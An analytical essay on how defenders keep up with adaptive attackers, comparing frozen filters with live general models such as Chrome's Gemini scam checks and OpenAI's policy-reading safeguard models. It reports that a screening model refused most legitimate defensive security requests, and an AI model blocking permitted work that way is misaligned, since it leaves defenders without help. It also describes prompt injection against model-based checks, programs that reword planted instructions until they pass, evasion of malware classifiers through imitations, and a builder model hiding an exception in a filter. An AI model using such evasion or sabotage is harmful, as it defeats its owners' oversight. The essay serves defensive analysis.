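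OpenAI has done the same on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that learned by playing against many defending models while those models learned too. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a scenario the attacker hadn't trained on, fewer than 4% of its attempts to plant instructions in GPT-5.6's reading material succeeded. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and settings they had kept out of its training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. These are the company's own figures for a general model, and its researchers call robustness "far from solved".

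However good the training, the owner eventually has to stop and release a defence, and the attacker can then adapt to it. *AutoDojo* (2026) makes this point about its own attack program, which rewords planted instructions until they pass. If an owner trains a detector on the program's output, the program can run again on the new detector. The defences that held up best against it restricted where an AI agent could get the details of an action, such as the account number for a payment, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Like the verified rule that blocks payments to unlisted accounts, this approach works only if someone can say in advance which sources are legitimate.

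### Limiting what attackers learn

Limits on feedback work much better for a defender that is already hard to evade. Suppose an owner allows each account 100 tries a day. An attacker who needs 16 tries, as MAB-malware did against the untrained DCRat classifier, won't reach the limit, but one who needs 3,118 will take about a month with one account. Bans also work better for a defender that is hard to evade, because an attacker who needs only 16 tries may succeed before being banned. Both measures are much less effective if attackers can easily get new accounts.

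Delayed answers also slow the attacker. If each verdict takes an hour, 3,118 tries made one after another would take 130 days. The attacker could send them all at once, but then couldn't use the result of one try to improve the next. Wallace and colleagues found that, for the same number of queries, an attacker that could revise its work after each result succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. But honest users have to wait too, which rules out long delays for card payments.

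An owner can also avoid telling senders that they've been blocked, for example by accepting a message and then discarding it. A spammer can get round this by sending test messages to their own inbox, but someone whose invoice is wrongly blocked probably has no such inbox and won't know to telephone instead.

Monitoring many requests together can reveal an attack whose individual messages look harmless. Thousands of messages that differ by only one word suggest that someone is testing the filter. The attacker can respond by spreading the tests across accounts and mixing them with ordinary mail. There is little evidence on how well such measures work. For example, UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers used accounts exempt from bans, so it doesn't show how much bans would have slowed it.

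All these measures depend on the attacker having to query the owner's system, so they do little against someone who can test attacks on a private copy, as attackers can with antivirus software.

Attackers can also succeed with a rough imitation of a defence. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, sent files to a malware classifier, recorded its verdicts and trained their own classifiers to give the same answers. They disguised malware until it got past most of these imitations, then tried it on the real target. On AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, once they had verdicts on about a hundred apps, the evasion rate exceeded 80% against most of the defences they tested. Those apps were ordinary, not slight variations on a single program, so monitoring for near-identical requests would probably have missed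 them.

Attackers who had the defender's training data could build an imitation of the defender without seeing any of its verdicts. Their disguised malware got past most of the defences on AndroZoo more than 80% of the time, although most defences on a Windows collection resisted it. This is a particular concern for defenders built by AI, because the materials used to build them may be public. ARMS works from public rules, catalogues and scripted attacks, and one of the models it can use is available to anyone. An attacker could run the same process and practise against the resulting defender.

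### Giving customers different defenders

If every customer has the same filter, an evasion that works once works everywhere. Suppose an owner divides customers equally among m versions, and an evasion developed for one version also works on each of the others with probability s. On average, the share of customers it reaches is:

1/m + (1 − 1/m) × s

With ten versions, an evasion reaches 55% of customers if s is 50%, and about 12% if s is 2.5%. If s is 100%, the extra versions don't help.

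In the Go experiments, s was very low, but that may matter little. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program with a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against it. After retraining, the adversary won 78%, even though the new program searched far more positions per move. OpenAI's researchers also found that attacks developed against one of nine models didn't always work on the other eight. Varying the defender therefore makes the attacker search again for each version, but later searches may be shorter because the attacker can adapt a method that already works.

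Versions that look different can share a weakness. The ring attack also works on several Go programs from other developers. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that these programs learn by playing against themselves. Ten spam filters that one builder model wrote from the same old mail might also share blind spots.

An owner can also change the defender over time, which researchers call a moving target defence. Some of these systems switch among several classifiers, and others replace their classifiers after a set number of queries. Rashid and Such tested four such systems alongside more conventional defences, and the table gives their results for attackers without the training data. One of the four, *StratDef*, chooses among varied classifiers according to a calculated strategy. The last column shows how often a disguised program that got past *StratDef* once did so again.

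| Collection | Highest evasion rate using imitations | Average evasion rate using direct queries | Repeat success against StratDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 96.3% | 72% | 95% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 96.1% | 90.3% | 65% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 42.3% | 69% | 53% |

Attacks that queried the defence directly usually needed fewer than 150 tries. A program that had passed once passed every time against every moving defence except StratDef, so the changes gave almost no protection against reuse. Some of the systems hardly moved, always giving the same answer to the same file. Morphence replaced its classifiers after about 1,000 queries, a number Rashid and Such worked out by sending it the same file repeatedly. An attacker who needs 150 tries can finish long before then.

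*StratDef* (2022) describes earlier moving target systems as small groups of classifiers, mostly neural networks that differed only in how they were trained. StratDef uses more varied classifiers and was among the hardest to evade in Rashid and Such's tests, so variety may help. Another defence that was hard to evade blocked a file if any one of its classifiers flagged it, but it raised far more false alarms than most of the other defences because each added classifier adds its own.

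Rashid and Such don't report what it costs to test several versions, but the earlier figures give some idea. Ten versions of a rule at ADÉ's average charge would cost about $26 to generate and $300 to review. Finding rare faults is harder. In the earlier example, a trial on 1,000 machines had about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that crashes one in 10,000. If the owner divides those machines among ten versions, the chance of revealing such a fault in any one version falls to about 1%. To test each version as well as before, the owner needs ten times as many machines or a much longer wait, and a longer wait gives attackers more time to exploit the old version.

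## Do fast attackers force defenders to run general models live?

Better training and varied versions can add hours or days to evasion time, E, but some attacks are over in minutes. If a scam website disappears ten minutes after it opens, nobody can notice the site, rebuild a filter and release it in time to protect visitors. An owner could instead have a general model judge each case as it arrives. Google and OpenAI do this for some cases, and both gave speed as a reason.

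### What a live general model adds

A general model in live use is also frozen, in that its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change between updates. It learns nothing lasting from the messages it judges, but it can do more with each message than a spam filter can.

For example, a general model can use context. By comparing the message about changed bank details with the office's earlier correspondence, it could detect that the message came from a new address and that the supplier had never before demanded payment within the hour. An engineer could build either comparison into a narrow filter, but would have to think of it first.

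A general model can also apply a policy the same day it changes. Suppose the email provider's staff learn that fraudsters are posing as a new parcel company. They can add a sentence to the model's instructions, and the model can apply it to the next message. With a classifier, they would have to collect examples and train a replacement. In the formula for response time, R, the new sentence removes most of L and G, the time for labelling and generation. It doesn't shorten D, the delay before anyone notices the scam. A careful owner would still test the change and release it in stages, since a badly worded sentence could make the model block every genuine message from the parcel company.

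The model may detect a trick that no rule covers. In a ClickFix scam, for example, a web page shows a fake error with instructions to fix it by copying and running a command. A model that can work out what the command does may recognise the danger without any earlier example. But a scammer can also study a live model, and wording that gets past it once will probably work again until somebody changes the model or its instructions.

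### Scam sites that last ten minutes

Google's Chrome browser moved towards a live general model over four years. Its warnings come from Safe Browsing, a Google service that identifies dangerous sites. Google (2022) described how Chrome ran simple tests on a page and, if it looked suspicious, sent some of its visual features to Google's servers, where a computer-vision classifier judged whether it was a phishing page, a fake that collects passwords and other details. The classifier judged live pages, but it was a narrow product. *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* (Li and Bawa, 2024) then announced real-time checks of web addresses, because a few minutes can determine whether a threat is detectable.

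Checking an address helps only if Google already knows the site is dangerous. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, reported that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so Google's crawlers, the programs that visit and record web pages, may not reach it in time. Some sites also show crawlers a harmless page and visitors a scam. Google therefore put Gemini Nano, a small general model, on users' devices, where it could read the page the visitor saw. Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* adds that this could protect people even from scams nobody had seen before.

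Google first used the model against tech support scams, in which a page claims that the visitor's computer has a virus and presses them to pay for repairs or give a stranger remote control. The check had three steps:

1. Chrome looked for behaviour typical of these scams, such as a page taking control of the keyboard.
2. If it found any, it gave Gemini Nano the contents of the page and asked for particular facts, such as the page's purpose.
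3. It sent the answers to Safe Browsing, which combined them with other information about the site and decided whether to show a warning.

Chrome sent these answers only for people who had turned on Enhanced Protection, a stricter optional mode. But Google planned to add the dangerous sites it found this way to its blocklists, so the live model would also improve a simpler defence for everyone else.

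The ten-minute figure supports checking pages as they open, but it is little evidence that the checker has to be a general model. A list of known addresses comes too late for such sites, but even a narrow classifier on the device could judge a page in time. Bawa and colleagues chose a language model for a separate reason: it could cope with the variety of websites and adapt faster to new tactics. They cited only initial research for this. A site's lifetime is also not the same as E. A scammer may close a site after ten minutes and open the same page at another address, and a filter that recognises the page will still catch it.

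In October 2026, Google moved the check to a stronger Gemini model on its own servers. Punto Informatico's *Google Chrome* explains that the earlier version worked only on devices able to run the model. According to ETV Bharat's *Chrome Adds New Defences To Fight Online Scams* (2026), the new version covers everyone with Enhanced Protection, which more than a billion people had turned on by 2025. It also detects fake antivirus and browser-update pages. Chrome sends a page's text to the server only when the page shows strong signs of a scam. The model identifies the page's brand and purpose and scores how likely it is to be a scam, but Safe Browsing still makes the decision.

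Google says people with Enhanced Protection are ten times safer from scams than those in the standard mode. Help Net Security's *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (2026) reports that this figure comes from comparing the average number of warnings the two groups saw. More warnings may mean that Chrome stopped more scams, but false alarms would also raise the figure.

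Google also introduced a milder warning for sites that only resemble known scams, so it could show more warnings overall. Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, points out that Google's announcement omits the threshold for this warning, how many more warnings to expect, and how the owner of a wrongly flagged site could get a review. A legitimate shop that uses countdown timers and urgent offers could look much like a scam.

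Attackers can also bypass the browser's defences. ClickFix scams get visitors to run a command that downloads malware outside Chrome, where Chrome's download checks don't apply. Google responded by checking suspicious commands as people copy them. A live model that reads web pages would have missed the download itself, so Google would still have had to notice the new route and build a defence against it.

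### A policy that the model reads at runtime

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that read a written policy each time they judge a case. For example, the owner of a gaming forum can give a model a post and a policy on discussions of cheating, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. A conventional classifier instead infers the policy from thousands of hand-labelled examples, so its owner has to retrain it whenever the policy changes.

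The models are based on Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses on its own products. OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements of how a policy applied. The company says it can now change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. After a launch, OpenAI often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns more about the risks. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that changes take hours instead of weeks, but OpenAI's announcement gives no measured times.

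This flexibility takes a lot of computation. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing for the product, though OpenAI devotes the most computing to it when a product is new. Anthropic reduced the added computation for its later classifiers to about 1%. The companies were guarding against different things, so the comparison is rough.

OpenAI recommends the method when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when examples are scarce, or when explaining a verdict well matters more than reaching it quickly. It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate. A new scam has few examples, so a general model may be most useful in the first days of an attack, before the defender has enough data to train a small classifier.

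The published accuracy looks poor at first. Maginative reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* explains that the model received several policies at once, and an answer counted only if every label was correct. If there were five policies and the model judged each one correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, it would score:

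0.86⁵ ≈ 47%

The tests used fixed sets of examples, so they don't show how well the models would do against people who adapt to them.

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) adds written policies that developers can use with the same models to protect teenagers. Publishing text is much quicker than training a classifier for each risk. However, anyone can download the models, so an attacker who also has the published policy can practise privately on an exact copy of the defence. A developer can make that copy less useful by rewriting the policy and keeping the new version secret.

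### Delay, price and false alarms

A general model takes longer to judge each case than a small classifier, so the owner has to decide what to do with the case in the meantime. OpenAI sometimes shows content immediately and intervenes if Safety Reasoner later finds it unsafe. An email provider could similarly deliver a message and move it to the spam folder a few seconds later, but a bank can't easily recover a payment. Chrome's original check ran in the background to avoid interrupting the user. Bawa and colleagues listed "timing bypass" among the exploits they were studying, which presumably means a page that does its harm before the check finishes.

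The price depends on how many cases the model judges. In the earlier example, the spammer who beat each filter in six hours cost the provider $5,000 a day, and rebuilding didn't pay. Running a general model live would instead save:

b × L − N × u × c

Here b is the share of the loss that the model prevents, L is the daily loss, N is the number of messages a day, u is the share of messages the model judges, and c is the charge per message. Suppose the provider handles ten million messages a day and the model costs a tenth of a cent per message. Judging every message would cost $10,000 a day, twice the daily loss. Judging 1% would cost $100, which is worthwhile if the model prevents more than 2% of the loss. A live model can therefore be worthwhile against a spammer who adapts too fast for rebuilding to keep up, but only if the spammer's messages are among the few it judges.

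General models can also raise many false alarms. In *Trident*, Gemini wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless programs when it worked alone. The larger general model that Anthropic tried as a live judge also did worse than Anthropic's trained classifiers. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks, but they would also write better training examples, so the narrow classifiers might improve too.

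### Content written to mislead the model

A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is judging as text, so a scammer can put words on a page that are meant for the model and not the visitor. The words might be written to look like new instructions from the owner, or they might give a false explanation for something suspicious. Bawa and colleagues named this attack, called prompt injection, as a possible way to exploit Chrome's check. Prompt injection doesn't work on a spam filter that adds up scores for words, because that kind of filter can't follow instructions.

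In one of OpenAI's tests, fewer than 4% of planted instructions worked on GPT-5.6, which the company had trained to resist them, though other attacks succeeded more often. Even a 4% success rate is high for a defender that anyone can test. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87

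GPT-5.6 was carrying out tasks in these tests, and a model that only returns a verdict may be easier or harder to mislead. The reworded attacks in the CoDeL study showed that verdict-only guards can be weak too.

Chrome's design limits the damage because a scammer who controls every word on a page still doesn't control the reputation of the web address. If the text misleads Gemini, Safe Browsing may still classify the page correctly from the other evidence. That protection is weaker when a scammer takes over a site with a good reputation.

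### Giving a live model authority

Mistakes matter more when the model can act on them. An attacker who misleads a model that can close accounts or disconnect computers can use those powers against its owner. OpenAI lets Safety Reasoner block unsafe images, and unsafe output from the video generator Sora 2, in real time. This authority is modest, because a user whose request is wrongly blocked only loses a picture or a video.

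OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A defender could use those skills to find weaknesses before criminals do, but doesn't need them to sort email. An owner who gave such a model permanent access to a network would have to guard against the model as well as the attackers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists protections that include sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

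Most owners would also have to rent the model from a company that may restrict its use, whereas a frozen filter on their own servers keeps working whatever the supplier decides. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports OpenAI's warning that its screening of security requests could block legitimate defensive work. The generally available GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of sensitive requests, compared with 95% for a specialised version in a restricted programme. The requests involved tasks such as developing exploits, which a spam filter never has to do, so the gap overstates the problem for an ordinary detector. But defenders can need help with sensitive tasks in an emergency. A security architect quoted by the magazine said that responders at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had been unable to use frontier models during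 a security incident there.

### Arrangements in between

Few owners need to choose between a frozen filter and a general model that judges everything. One compromise is a filter that takes little compute and passes doubtful cases to a general model, as in Chrome and *Trident*. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI sets a small classifier to high recall, so it passes on nearly all the relevant material and some harmless material. Safety Reasoner then reviews that material.

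The cheap filter limits how much the general model can help:

Recall = d + q × r

Here d is the share of attacks that the filter blocks, q is the share it passes to the general model, and r is the general model's recall on those. If d is 50%, q is 30% and r is 95%, the combined recall is 78.5%. A perfect general model would raise it only to 80%, because the filter delivers the other 20% of attacks without sending them to the general model. An attacker who understands this will try to look clearly harmless to the filter or, in Chrome's case, avoid whatever behaviour triggers the check.

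The owner can make this harder by also giving the general model a random sample of delivered mail. Suppose a spammer sends a million copies of a message over a day and the model reads 1% of delivered mail. The model has a 95% chance of reading at least one of the first 300 copies, which go out in about half a minute. If it recognises the spam, the provider can notice the attack in seconds rather than hours. But the model would read about 100,000 messages a day, so even a 1% false positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms. The provider would need a program that raises an alert only when several similar messages are flagged.

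Alternatively, the general model can stay offline and rebuild the filter whenever an alarm goes off. Suppose the alarm takes an hour to go off, labelling, generation and automatic tests take another hour, and the new filter gets a ten-minute trial before release. R is then 130 minutes. The provider is exposed about 27% of the time against an attacker who needs six hours, and 93% of the time against one who needs ten minutes.

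That timetable leaves little time for human review. A builder model that can replace the filter in two hours with nobody checking has almost as much control over the mail as a model that judges every message. The remaining protection is a set of automatic tests that the builder model can't change. An attacker who can trigger the alarm and supply the examples can also quickly influence the next filter.

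A third possibility is a live model that advises but can't act. If a fixed program makes the decision, as in Safe Browsing, this adds almost no delay. If an analyst decides and spends two minutes on each recommendation, they can handle 240 in an eight-hour day. That may be enough for suspected break-ins at one company but not for ten million emails. Busy analysts may also start approving recommendations without reading them. The owner could let the model take small, reversible steps, such as holding a payment for an hour, and leave permanent ones to people.

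The table compares these arrangements, using the invented charges from the email example.

| Arrangement | Response to a new trick | Model charges | What the general model controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model judges everything | Seconds, if it recognises the trick | $10,000 a day | Every decision |
| Filter passes on doubtful cases | Seconds, if the filter passes the case on and the model recognises it | $100 a day for 1% of mail | Decisions on doubtful cases |
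| General model rebuilds the filter on alarm | About two hours with no human review | Charged per rebuild, nothing per message | The next filter, subject to tests |
| General model advises | Seconds if a program decides, minutes or hours if a person does | $100 a day for 1% of mail, plus any staff time | Nothing directly, but it influences whoever decides |

### The case for keeping general models offline

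An attacker can still practise against a live general model, because its weights are fixed like those of any other frozen defender, and can also try to persuade it to allow an attack. If many companies rent the same model, an evasion developed against one of them may work against the rest. A narrow filter is still cheaper, easier to test and less dangerous when misled, and it may be more accurate when there are plenty of examples. An owner who accepts this argument would respond to faster attackers with faster rebuilding, verified parsers, and fixed rules such as blocking payments to unlisted accounts. Drexler's view that people can benefit from a capable system through its products would then also apply to security.

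This argument is persuasive for attacks that resemble earlier ones, and *Trident*'s rules suggest that many do, at least when nobody is targeting the rules. It is less persuasive when the right verdict depends on context that nobody thought to give the filter, such as a supplier's usual way of asking for payment. Faster rebuilding also has limits, because a better builder model doesn't make victims complain sooner or rare faults appear earlier. An owner who keeps the general model offline still has to trust it somewhat, because it could hide an exception in the filter it builds.

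### The case that this cannot last

Suppose an owner responds to each evasion in four hours, which would be fast for a company that releases updates in stages. An attacker who needs 48 hours for each evasion can then get through 8% of the time, by the exposure formula R/(E + R). If AI tools cut E to one hour, the share rises to 80%, and at ten minutes it reaches 96%. At that speed, the owner needs a defence that can judge an unfamiliar case on the spot. Companies that refuse to use a general model would lose money and customers to those that use one. Drexler expected this pressure wherever reaction time matters. Chrome's history seems to confirm it, with a narrow live classifier in 2022, a small general model in 2025 and a stronger one in 2026.

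The exposure formula describes one attacker who beats every release, but the argument uses it as the share of all attacks that succeed. Most spammers may never find a way through, and the old filter keeps stopping them. Vercel judged that its firewall rules had been highly effective against real attackers, even though the rules had 20 known bypasses.

A live model also has an evasion time and a response time. Suppose attackers need ten hours to evade it, compared with one hour for the filter. If the owner can repair the weakness in four hours by changing the instructions, exposure falls from 80% to 29%. But if the repair requires retraining the model and takes a month, exposure rises to almost 99%. Whether the owner gains depends on how often new instructions are enough to repair a weakness, and neither Google's announcements nor OpenAI's include a figure for that.

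Both companies have so far not used general models for most cases. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide what Safety Reasoner should assess, and Chrome uses Gemini only for pages that already look like scams. Short-lived sites gave Google a strong reason to judge pages as visitors open them, but Google did not have to run a general model on every page or let the model block pages by itself.
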